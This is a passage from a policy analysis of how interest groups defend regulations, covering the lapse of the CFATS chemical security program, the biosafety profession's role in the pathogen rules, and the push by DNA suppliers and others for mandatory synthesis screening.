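Meanwhile, the government lost much of its ability to restart the program. GAO found that the number of CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. The cuts ended most site visits under ChemLock, a voluntary program CISA had offered companies as a partial substitute. GAO recommended voluntary watchlist checks, much like those the council had requested for lower-risk sites in 2019. The department refused, citing privacy, legal problems and cost.

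Nobody has shown whether companies kept their security measures. The American Chemistry Council said in *Industry Calls on Congress to Reinstate CFATS* that its members would continue to invest in security, and its code gives them a reason to. Sites outside the trade associations have no such code. The Congressional Research Service noted that a company might leave its cameras and fences in place but stop paying people to monitor them.

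The effect on security is just as uncertain. CISA told GAO in June 2026 that it had not assessed the effects of ending CFATS, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could review. The number of attacks would not settle the question either, because terrorist attacks on American chemical plants are so rare that three years would likely pass without one whether or not the program existed.

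Greenwood reports CISA's estimate that 54,000 people would gain access to sensitive areas without a check in the first six months of the lapse. If the earlier rate held, one or two of them would have been on the watchlist.

### What an expiry date does to a coalition

When a program has an expiry date, its supporters have to pass a law to keep it. CFATS was temporary, so Paul could make it lapse by blocking its renewal. If it had been permanent, he would have needed majorities in both houses, and probably the president's signature, to repeal it. Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has no expiry date, so the companies that dislike it have spent twenty years winning exemptions.

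Repeated renewals add to the danger. If each one has a 95 percent chance of passing in time, the chance that all five pass is about 77 percent (0.95^5), so even a popular program would have almost a one in four chance of lapsing at some point. Companies understood this problem, and Whelchel had asked Congress for longer authorizations so that companies could plan their spending.

The program ended in 2023 without anyone in the government finding that it had failed or that the threat had gone away. The Senate committee held no hearing on its effectiveness, so the expiry date did not force legislators to check whether the program still worked, which is the usual argument for having one.

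The coalition was also broad but not strongly committed. Its members wanted CFATS renewed, but most could manage without it, because its lapse also freed chemical companies from inspections and paperwork. Distributors would have preferred to keep the law, but they could still sell chemicals without it. A compliance industry that depended on the program for revenue might have fought harder, although even that might not have persuaded a senator who wanted something unrelated in return.

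### Answers to the four questions

CFATS cost chemical companies money, though it also reduced the advantage of competitors that spent less on security. The companies did not depend on the program for their income. Consultants and CISA's inspectors depended on it more directly, but the companies and their associations led the public campaign.

Chemical companies tried to keep the security program. They testified in 2018 and 2019, backed the renewal bills in 2023, and were still seeking a way around the Senate in 2024.

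The chemical companies had allies outside the industry. Unions had supported an extension, and CISA's director warned a month after the lapse that the danger was growing every day (Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023)). She had a stake in the program because her agency ran it. Environmental groups were less useful allies because they wanted a stricter program than the industry did.

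CFATS ended while the officials responsible for it still considered the threat serious, so the case cannot show whether such a coalition would keep a rule that had outlived its purpose. It does show that a rule with paying supporters, moral allies and 409 votes in the House can still lapse because its renewal also required a vote in the Senate.

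## Biosafety professionals and the rules on dangerous pathogens

Two sets of federal rules cover much American laboratory work on dangerous pathogens. The select agent regulations are meant to keep listed germs and toxins away from people who might misuse them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, has guidelines for preventing accidents in genetic research. Unlike the chemical security program, neither set has an expiry date.

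The rules support a small profession of biosafety officers, committee administrators and trainers, along with a few companies that sell reviews of gene-therapy trials. Members of the profession have regular chances to defend outdated rules because the government must review its list of select agents every two years.

### How the select agent rules grew

*Strengthening Security and Oversight at Biological Research Laboratories* (Greenberger 2009) lists the laws that form the basis for the rules, the oldest of which is an antiterrorism act of 1996. The early rules dealt mainly with shipments between laboratories. In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and two senators, and five people died.

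The Patriot Act, which became law that October, regulated the possession of select agents for the first time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*. It also denied access to "restricted persons", including people with criminal records and visitors from certain countries. Congress added further requirements in the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002.

A laboratory that wants to keep a select agent must now register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture. The FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access. The laboratory also needs written plans for security, safety and emergencies, and federal inspectors visit to check whether it follows them.

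In 2016 the government proposed more detailed duties, such as a written risk assessment for each agent and proof that a laboratory's method of killing the agent works. In its comments, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), whose members are mostly scientists, accepted most of the new duties but objected to the time inspectors spent counting vials. Some virus samples had thawed and spoiled during these counts. A count could also miss a theft, because bacteria and viruses multiply and a thief could take a trace from a vial and grow more without changing the number of vials.

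The FBI eventually concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters. Registration offers limited protection against someone who is already allowed to handle the agent, although background checks and supervision might help.

### Biosafety committees

The NIH Guidelines date from the 1970s, when scientists had just learned to move genes between organisms. An institution that takes NIH money for this kind of research must have an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews experiments with engineered genetic material. The committee needs at least five members, two of them from outside the institution.

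If a researcher wants to add a gene to a virus, the committee asks whether the change could make the virus more dangerous and decides which of four biosafety levels the laboratory must meet. Level 1 is for organisms that rarely make healthy people ill, and level 4 is for the most dangerous, such as Ebola.

NIH (2024) also gave the committees new responsibilities for research on gene drives, which can spread a chosen gene through a whole population of animals. Since June 2025, the committees have had to publish their meeting minutes, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

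### Posts, certificates and fees

The best available workforce figure comes from ABSA International, the professional association for biosafety staff. In its *Statement on NIH's Announcement of the Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2025), the association said it represented more than 1,900 experts worldwide. That is only a rough guide to the number of American jobs that depend on these rules, because it includes people in other countries and leaves out biosafety staff who are not members.

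ABSA International awards two certificates to biosafety professionals, and ASM's registry of microbiologists offers a third. Daniel Eisenman, who heads biosafety services at the review company Advarra, holds all three.

At least three companies, Advarra, Sabai Global and WCG Clinical, run biosafety committees for a fee. A university can set up its own committee, but a doctor's office that joins a gene-therapy trial rarely has the experts to do so and can hire a company instead. These trials deliver genetic material into patients, often inside a modified virus, so staff could be exposed to it.

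The companies depend on the requirement much more directly than corporate auditors depend on section 404(b). Suppose, with invented figures, that a company earns $150,000 by reviewing a trial at 50 clinics for $3,000 each. If NIH exempted trials of that kind, the company could lose all of that income, while an auditor keeps most of the fee from a newly exempt client. However, Advarra and WCG also earn income from ethics reviews of clinical trials.

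### What the rules cost researchers

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for signs that the laws passed after September 11 had harmed research. They compared publications on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the laws. They counted papers, authors and newcomers to the field, and used shared authorship to see which organizations worked together.

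By most of these measures the field grew after 2002, but it produced far fewer papers per dollar. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show That the USA PATRIOT Act* gives the main result as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research, measured by papers per million dollars. For anthrax, output fell from 17 papers per $1 million to 3, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. At those rates, the cost of a paper rose more than fivefold, from about $59,000 to about $333,000.

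The rules may not explain all of this increase, because the government also put much more money into the field after the anthrax letters. Suppose funding rises from $1 million to $10 million and the number of papers rises from 17 to 30. Output per million dollars then falls from 17 papers to 3, even if the rules cost nothing. Papers can increase more slowly than funding because new laboratories take years to build, new researchers take time to train, and some of the money goes into vaccines instead of papers.

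Dias and colleagues provide good evidence that research became less productive per dollar, but weaker evidence of how much the rules contributed to the decline. Their study was not designed to measure how many thefts or attacks the rules prevented, so it cannot show whether the rules were worth the expense.

### Taking agents off the list

If biosafety professionals wanted to protect their work above all else, they would probably resist taking agents off the select agent list. A laboratory that works only with an unlisted agent needs no registration, FBI checks or select agent inspections.

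The government has removed agents from the list several times. In 2012 APHIS announced in *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* that it would take some plant pathogens off the list or no longer apply the rules to them. It had received 30 comments on its proposal from researchers, scientific organizations, laboratories and universities.

The next attempt failed. In 2016 HHS, the health department that includes CDC, asked whether it should remove six agents, including the bacteria that cause Q fever and typhus. Three others were species of *Brucella*, which mainly infect livestock but can also make people ill. ASM did not oppose the removals but warned against treating the organisms as harmless.

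Both departments left their lists unchanged in January 2017. APHIS said it had considered technical advice from experts and recommendations from federal advisory groups. Some of those experts may have worked in biosafety, but APHIS did not credit any professional body with the decision in that explanation. In CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2020), HHS said it was considering removals again and would take into account 35 comments on the earlier proposal. APHIS's review that year drew 221 comments, according to the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2020).

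When the government proposed removing the *Brucella* species from the select agent list in 2024, the profession supported it. ABSA International's *Comments and Recommendations for HHS/USDA Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) also recommended automatically dropping any site that had held no select agents for three years, which would mean less compliance work. The association warned that a new training requirement for people who work near select agents could take a lot of time and money while doing little or nothing to reduce risk.

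COGR, the universities' association on research regulation, also supported removing *Brucella* from the select agent list in its *Response to Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Possession, Use, and Transfer* (2024). Five agents, including the three *Brucella* species, came off the list on January 16, 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*.

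CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2024) proposed removing one agent, the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin, from Tier 1, the group with the strictest security. The final rule kept the bacteria in Tier 1 (CDC, 2024). ABSA International's comments did not mention Tier 1.

### NIH rewrites its guidelines

In September 2025 NIH began replacing its guidelines with a broader biosafety policy. ABSA International organized its members to take part and gave them three comment templates. One of these, *Comment on NIH Biosafety Modernization Listening Session* (2025), asked NIH for resources and training for committees and biosafety staff. ASM (2025) also wrote to support the effort.

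In March 2026, ABSA International (2026) gave the fullest statement of what the profession wanted. It asked NIH to cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as engineered genetic material, and to apply one approach to risk regardless of who funds the research. It also asked for biosafety oversight to get support and funding comparable to that of the committees that review research on people and animals. These changes would probably create work for ABSA's members.

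In the same letter, the association asked for less review of low-risk research. Routine cloning of harmless marker genes, for example, would need only registration or approval by a biosafety officer. The association also wanted NIH to stop requiring reports of minimal-risk accidents and to remove duties that duplicated those of other agencies.

ABSA International also strongly opposed requiring biosafety officers to hold advanced degrees or credentials. Stigler's theory would predict the opposite, since a credential requirement would limit entry to the profession and increase demand for the association's own certificates. The association said credentials were often unavailable until mid-career and too expensive for some people. It may also have been protecting members who had none.

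Members did not all agree in the association's survey. One wanted compulsory credentials and outside training for people in leading safety roles. Others wanted NIH to hand its oversight role to agencies with legal power to regulate, a proposal that drew nine "likes". ASM members with biosafety expertise suggested to NIH (2026) that biosafety officers could make some decisions that now need NIH's approval.

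The commercial committees met NIH separately in early 2026:

- Sabai Global staff told NIH (2026) that less committee review of gene-therapy trials might leave a gap, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not oversee biosafety in those trials. They added that small clinics benefit from a committee's expertise.
- Advarra staff raised a similar concern with NIH (2026). They also wanted a quicker way to register trial sites, which would help clinics but would also make the company's service easier to sell.
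- WCG staff told NIH (2026) that covering natural organisms made sense. They also supported letting a biosafety officer or a few members approve some research on a committee's behalf.

Sabai's warning is the clearest example of a company defending a rule it makes money from, but the warning may still be correct. WCG described its reviews as protecting the pharmacy staff who mix a product and the people who give it to patients, while the FDA focuses on whether the product is safe and effective for patients. Sabai staff also acknowledged that some trials pose minimal biosafety risk.

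NIH published its draft policy in August 2026. Under NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy would cover natural pathogens that infect people, but a single committee member or small group could approve lower-risk work. Institutions that work at the two highest biosafety levels or with gene drives would have to appoint a biosafety officer.

The draft would still require committee review of gene-therapy products that can spread from the patient, copy themselves or insert themselves into the patient's DNA. It would also require review of higher-risk delivery methods, such as spraying a product into the air. Treating a single patient outside a trial under the FDA's expanded-access rules would not need review. The companies could therefore lose some reviews but keep those with the strongest safety justification.

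Another clause makes their position less certain because it would let research overseen by a different federal agency proceed once that agency has cleared it. Read broadly, this could let the FDA's approval replace committee review, although the draft also bars clinical trials in its listed categories from starting without a committee's approval. NIH took comments until October 19 and, according to its *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026), planned a final policy for the fall.

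### The May 2025 executive order

Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in May 2025, went further than the profession had asked. It called for new restrictions on research that could make pathogens more dangerous and a new policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA. It also required officials to revise or replace a 2024 policy on risky pathogen research.

Six weeks before the order, Schultz-Cherry, Bohn and Owens, the leaders of ASM, ABSA International and COGR, had written to NIH about that 2024 policy, which was about to take effect. They asked for the documents institutions needed to comply and for contacts who could answer questions. They also wanted biosafety experts to help write later policies of this kind, but they did not ask for a ban on more research.

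ABSA International's *Position Statements, Reviews & Comments* lists letters going back to 2010, including four on reviews of the select agent list, but none on the 2025 order. The association may have had no agreed view, or may have thought it unwise to fight the order publicly. One member who answered its survey feared the "weaponization of biosafety policies to discredit science".

The White House issued the resulting policy on July 28, 2026. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), it bans federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that could have serious consequences for society and that, for example, makes a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. Projects that NIH had paused in 2025 because they might meet the definition remained suspended.

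Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must now set up a review body, name a contact and attest that their proposed research does not meet the definition. A separate national board will review research for all federal agencies.

These duties are likely to give compliance staff more work, even though the main professional bodies did not publicly campaign for them. The earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, which is fairly easy to check, but the new one depends on what an experiment might lead to, so someone with expertise must judge each doubtful project. However, projects that the government bans do not need a biosafety officer.

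### When specialists know the danger

Biosafety officers may favor rules because they know what goes wrong in laboratories. They investigate spills and infections and see which researchers ignore instructions. Legislators should ask them whether a rule is useful.

Biosafety officers can also value rules for reasons other than pay. One officer who answered the ABSA International survey complained that the official who recruits star researchers may also oversee their compliance. An officer who wants to stop an unsafe experiment at such an institution has a stronger argument if a federal rule forbids it. The rule gives the officer authority and may make people in the laboratory and nearby safer.

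The profession's requests give some support to this explanation. An association interested only in creating work would have little reason to ask for fewer reviews of harmless organisms or to support removing *Brucella*. But the requests don't rule out self-interest, since officers with too much paperwork also benefit when low-risk reviews disappear, and the association asked for more funding at the same time.

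### What the four questions show about biosafety

Commercial committees' income from biosafety reviews depends directly on the NIH requirement. The jobs of many biosafety officers and administrators depend partly on federal rules, but laboratories would need some safety staff even without those rules, because accidents are expensive and workplace safety law would still apply.

The profession tries to influence the rules by writing letters, organizing its members and meeting officials. It has asked for broader coverage and more resources, but also for fewer agents on the list and less review of low-risk work. The commercial committees come closest to defending a source of income, although WCG staff supported a quicker form of review.

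Biosafety professionals also have moral allies. Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for stronger oversight of pathogen research, told NIH (2026) that the new policy should apply to everyone and become law. It also wanted biosafety committees to have resources similar to those of other institutional bodies, a request close to ABSA International's.

No public record shows the biosafety profession keeping an obsolete rule in force. The closest case is *Brucella*, which stayed listed for nine years after the government proposed removing it in 2016. ASM did not oppose that proposal, and ABSA International supported the one that succeeded. This evidence comes from public letters, so it doesn't rule out private lobbying.

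NIH's final policy could show more clearly how much influence the commercial committees have. If NIH restores full committee review for low-risk trials after the companies object, without new evidence of danger to clinic staff, the reversal would look more like the result of lobbying. Such evidence would support the companies' safety argument.

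## DNA synthesis companies and mandatory order screening

A laboratory can order DNA online by sending a company the genetic sequence as text, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Synthetic DNA helps scientists develop vaccines and study disease, but someone could also try to use it to make a dangerous virus or toxin. Some suppliers have screened their orders for this reason since the early 2000s, although no American law imposed a general duty to do so.

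Executive Order 14292, the 2025 order behind the ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, also called for a new policy on DNA orders, which the White House issued on November 5, 2026. Suppliers that want to sell to federally funded researchers will have to screen orders, and several large suppliers want Congress to require the same of every competitor. Many of these groups had organized and begun asking for a rule years before one existed.

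### What suppliers check and what it costs

Screening begins with software that compares an ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, an employee looks into the customer, their institution and the planned use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Suppliers also verify customers' identities, much as banks do when opening accounts, and keep records that investigators could use later.

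Expert staff account for much of the expense of screening. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes comments that the federal health department, HHS, requested in 2020. Some commenters said that screening had become a much larger share of the cost of making short strands of DNA, because synthesis kept getting cheaper while expert review of matches did not.

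Suppose a supplier spends an average of $5 per order on screening. That adds 5 percent to an order that costs $100 to make, but 25 percent to one that costs $20. As the cost of making DNA falls, a competitor that skips screening gains a larger percentage cost advantage.

### How a voluntary code became a federal condition

Blue Heron Biotech was one of the first companies to screen its orders. After the attacks of 2001, it helped test Blackwatch, a screening program from the Seattle firm Craic Computing. So outside firms were developing screening tools years before the government offered suppliers any guidance.

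In 2006 Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to agree on common practices. According to Epstein and colleagues, the founders wanted to prevent misuse, and also to lobby for sensible, well-defined regulation before something went wrong. A 2004 law against making the smallpox virus had worried suppliers, because its broad wording might turn an innocent order into a serious crime. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

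Suppliers then disagreed about how much screening was worth paying for. An association of five German companies drafted a code under which human experts would review suspicious matches. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper, fully automated check against a prepared list. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said many firms already used more effective methods, and the two companies withdrew their plan within months. Their preference for the cheaper standard runs against the theory of raising rivals' costs, under which large incumbents should favor the expensive one.

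That November, DNA2.0, GeneArt, Blue Heron and two other suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol called for checks on sequences and customers, expert review of possible pathogen orders, and records kept for eight years. HHS published draft guidance eight days later, and the consortium called it largely consistent with its own protocol. A federal working group had been studying the subject since 2007, so the companies may have been anticipating the government as much as leading it. When HHS issued the final version in 2010, some in the industry were relieved to have a standard, while others thought it was less strict than what companies already did.

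Since then the federal texts have covered more products and become more binding:

| Federal text | What it covers | Force | How the government checks suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Double-stranded DNA | Voluntary | It doesn't |
| 2023 guidance | DNA and RNA, with advice for buyers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines | Voluntary | It doesn't |
| 2024 framework | Purchases by federally funded researchers | Condition of funding | Suppliers declare their own compliance |
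| 2026 policy (NSTM-6) | Purchases with federal life-science funding | Condition of funding, with stated penalties | A federal agency verifies screening tools and tests suppliers |

A federal biosecurity board recommended the funding condition as early as 2006. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research center, reported that most suppliers already followed the voluntary guidance. It added that a condition on federally funded researchers' purchases would give suppliers a strong incentive to comply, because those researchers made up a large part of the American market.

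President Biden ordered such a condition in October 2023, as part of an executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before federal agencies had produced the standards and tests it called for. On May 5, nine days after the purchasing requirement in the resulting framework was due to begin, Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months.

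During the gap, researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they were unsure which guidelines applied. As late as October 2026, Ram (2026) warned suppliers in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that a tougher standard would begin on October 13. That was the date for the second stage of the 2024 framework, which Epstein and colleagues consider rescinded.

This confusion gives supporters of screening a reason to prefer a law that a new president cannot withdraw. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that policy reversals between administrations could "undermine market incentives" for adopting screening.

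### The November 2026 policy

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns for screening, explains the new policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the laboratory), only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must use a screening tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

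NIST, a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department, will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences that need closer review, and run realistic tests of tools and suppliers. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers could choose commercial, open-source or in-house software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide for companies.

Buyers who violate the policy can also lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A university with hundreds of laboratories may well respond by requiring them all to buy through one office from a short list of suppliers.

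That would mean more work for the university's compliance staff. MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt expects a heavy new workload for biosafety officers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. The biosafety profession did not have to campaign for this work.

The White House is phasing in the policy over 340 days, and it will take full effect in October 2027. Officials must review it at least every four years. Unlike the chemical security program, which expired, the policy has no end date, but a future administration can rewrite it without approval from Congress.

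It could also weaken without repeal. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy of Stanford told *Science* that the agency has a lot to do in little time, without certain funding. If NIST cannot verify tools on schedule, officials will have to delay the requirement or let suppliers vouch for themselves again.

The policy's largest gap is that it covers only recipients of federal research money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25 percent of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. NTI expects that suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may screen everyone, but nothing requires it, and a supplier with only privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening.

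### Bills that would cover every supplier

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, in January 2026. It would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders, whoever pays for the research. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the bill also provides for audits and adversarial testing, in which testers try to find a system's weaknesses. The bill would also have the government review its biosecurity powers to streamline oversight. Epstein and colleagues note that the Commerce Department would have to draw up the list of sequences of concern.

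The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes a House bill by Representatives Pfluger and Houlahan, probably the same one, as narrower than the Senate's. On November 12, 2026, NTI was still asking the sponsors and committee leaders to combine S. 3741 and H.R. 10197.

NTI wants the combined bill to cover both foreign and American customers, and to require the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years. NTI hopes the bill will pass early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that the current Congress has not passed by then.

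California's AB 1864, which Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced in February 2026, would set similar requirements within the state. It was still a proposal in July, when Jason Gammack, the head of a DNA company, praised California for acting but argued for one federal standard. Unlike NSTM-6, the California law would cover private buyers, but it would apply in only one state.

A federal law would be harder to undo than NSTM-6, which a president can replace without Congress. But Congress would have to pass it, and a single senator's objection was enough to end the chemical security program.

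In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) see strong momentum for a screening law. They count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. That total includes letters, reports and announcements as well as executive orders and bills, so it is a better measure of attention than of the chance that a law will pass.

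### Why suppliers ask for regulation

In July 2026, Gammack, who runs the synthetic DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, set out the suppliers' case in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He says openly that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn down a sale, while suppliers that skip it "may win the order". He wants all suppliers held to the same rules, with audits and real consequences. The chemical companies asked for the same thing when they wanted their security program renewed.

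Gammack gives no figures for lost orders, but the complaint is plausible and also appears in the preamble to NSTM-6. A supplier could support it with records of customers who left for a cheaper competitor that did not screen. Without such records, it is hard to tell whether these competitors take a large share of sales or are mainly a good argument for a law.

Suppliers also fear an attack with synthetic DNA because, Epstein and colleagues write, they understand how badly it would damage their future markets. One careless supplier could cause that damage for all of them. Epstein and colleagues also describe a view that a common standard protects suppliers from liability, because a company that followed it can show it took reasonable care. A rule that prevented an attack would therefore benefit suppliers financially even if it burdened none of their competitors.

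American companies have also publicly supported legislation. Mehta and Hopkins name Twist and Ginkgo among those that endorsed screening bills, and NTI reports that major American suppliers have supported a law covering the whole domestic market. This is fairly strong evidence that the companies acted to get a rule, though an endorsement costs much less than the liquor stores in Arkansas spent on lawyers.

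### Paid tools and free ones

Screening software companies have a more direct interest than the suppliers, because the rule creates customers for them. *Sequence Screening* (2024), a brochure from the screening tool vendor Signature Science, opens with that year's federal framework. It points out that many suppliers and buyers will need to learn screening quickly, some for the first time. This ordinary advertising shows that the company used the rule to find customers, but it does not show whether the company lobbied for the rule.

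NSTM-6 could help vendors more than the 2024 framework did, because suppliers must now use a tool that NIST has verified. A supplier with its own software would presumably have to get it verified or buy someone else's. Vendors with verified tools will be able to charge more if NIST verifies only a few, because suppliers will have fewer alternatives.

Vendors also compete with free tools. The MIT Media Lab started SecureDNA in 2019 to automate screening, reduce false alarms and keep customers' orders confidential. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) offers the Common Mechanism, a free, open-source program. NTI and the World Economic Forum had called for such a tool in 2020.

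In a hypothetical case, a supplier would spend $20,000 a year on staff time to run a free screening tool. A vendor whose product needs no extra staff can charge up to $20,000 a year. If the product also saves the supplier $10,000 by raising fewer false alarms, the vendor can charge up to $30,000. Although the law requires the supplier to screen, the vendor cannot charge $100,000, because the supplier would switch to the free tool. This price limit holds only if NIST verifies at least one free tool and someone keeps paying to maintain it.

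Some suppliers still do not screen orders, even though free screening software is available. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a paper by the developers of the Common Mechanism, argues that suppliers need further incentives, particularly outside the United States. A supplier that uses free software must still pay people to investigate matches and must sometimes refuse a sale.

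The vendors may have more at stake as technology changes. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* mentions Radical Numerics, a startup that says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens. If NIST raises its standards to keep up with AI, companies like this could sell suppliers better tools every few years. Vendors would then have a reason to favor frequent updates, which security may also require. Their sales figures and lobbying disclosures would show how much they have at stake and whether they have tried to influence the standards.

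### AI executives and nonprofit advocates

On June 3, 2026, scientists, executives and former officials published a letter asking Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory (text in GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Molinari (2026), in *L'appello di scienziati e big-tech in America*, put the total at more than seventy and also named Alexandr Wang of Meta.

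ChinaTalk points out that screening hardly affects AI development because the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers. An AI company might also gain if screening made its models less dangerous, since lawmakers would then have less reason to restrict the models themselves. The executives may still be sincere, and they are right that a design on a computer cannot infect anyone until someone makes it. But their request is weak evidence of how much they would give up for safety, because screening would affect their companies so little.

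The AI companies were asking for a rule that suppliers also supported. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed the letter too, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that organized the letter with the Institute for Progress. Gammack was one of the signatories.

Nonprofits make much of the moral case for screening and do some of the practical work. The Johns Hopkins center ran a website to help researchers find suppliers that claimed to meet the 2024 framework. NTI helped start the project that led to the Common Mechanism, a screening tool. The biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio has hired Tessa Alexanian, who spent several years building that tool, to run its DNA security program.

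In Yandle's terms these groups are Baptists, since they don't profit from each order a supplier screens. They still have something to lose, because their staff have built careers around screening and donors may give less to a group whose main cause has faded. The experts also move between organizations and write together. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026), for example, has co-authors from both IBBIS and SecureDNA. These connections help a small field share knowledge, but they also mean that several supportive papers may not be independent opinions.

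### Do the details favor large suppliers?

Suppliers that already screen orders will spend less to comply with the new policy than those starting from nothing. Mehta and Hopkins say that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened their orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. New costs would therefore fall mostly on small companies, as they did when section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act began to apply to small listed firms.

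Every supplier, whatever its size, will have to learn the standard, install a verified tool and prepare for NIST's tests. The penalties on buyers may also favor well-known suppliers. If a mistake could cost a university its federal funding, the person who approves purchases may avoid even a certified small supplier.

The older rules show some influence from the large suppliers' consortium, the IGSC. A 2022 California law required the state university system to write guidance on buying synthetic DNA and to consider adopting the IGSC's criteria. Chemical associations sought similar recognition for their private security codes. NSTM-6 instead has NIST write the standards, which gives the consortium less control over them, although its members can still advise the agency.

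The market is also international. Zakaria and colleagues report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34 percent of suppliers are in China. An American law could exclude foreign competitors that don't screen. But large Chinese companies such as BGI already belong to the IGSC, so the law would not protect American suppliers from all foreign competition.

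Mehta and Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins center, warn of regulatory capture because large incumbents can comply more easily than small rivals and could benefit from regulation at their expense. They still support a law and recommend expanding the independent companies that screen orders for suppliers. The government could do this with tax incentives, export credit and a certification program backed by NIST.

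They argue that this expansion would protect against capture. A small supplier could hire a screening service instead of building an expensive department, and clear public standards would help new services enter the market. They cite American drug-testing laboratories as a precedent. Those laboratories grew because the Food and Drug Administration set strict standards, and they then sold their services abroad.

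This is a reasonable answer to capture by large suppliers, but it creates another group with a reason to defend the rule. The mandate would create much of the screening companies' market, and tax incentives would give them another government benefit to protect. Competition would hold down their prices but would not stop them from lobbying together to keep screening compulsory, much as the testing laboratories defended OSHA's certification requirement. Mehta and Hopkins treat the growth of this industry as an economic gain and do not consider what the industry might do if screening became less useful.

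They warn that without reliable ways to measure what a screening tool detects, mandates could become "compliance exercises without substantive security value", but they believe NIST's methods are now good enough to support a wider requirement. They also caution that forcing suppliers to use outside services too early could shrink the market.

### Who objects

Most of the objections Epstein and colleagues record concern costs and definitions, and few oppose screening altogether. Commenters on the 2022 draft guidance wanted a clearer definition of a dangerous sequence and help paying for screening. In 2024, after complaints, officials narrowed the draft framework to cover only those genes from regulated organisms that contribute to disease or toxicity. That change should have reduced false alarms for both small and large suppliers.

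In 2021 Maryland considered a bill to certify suppliers and fine those operating without a certificate up to $1,000 a day. The Maryland Tech Council, a business group, opposed it, testifying that this was a matter for federal regulation and that different state rules might conflict. The bill was withdrawn before a floor vote. The council's argument was against Maryland's bill in particular, but with no federal requirement in place, it also helped keep screening voluntary.

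Other critics doubt the value of a rigid rule. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, favored voluntary guidelines because regulations are "static and hard to modify" when technology changes quickly. The four-year review in NSTM-6 and NIST's power to update the standards partly address this concern.

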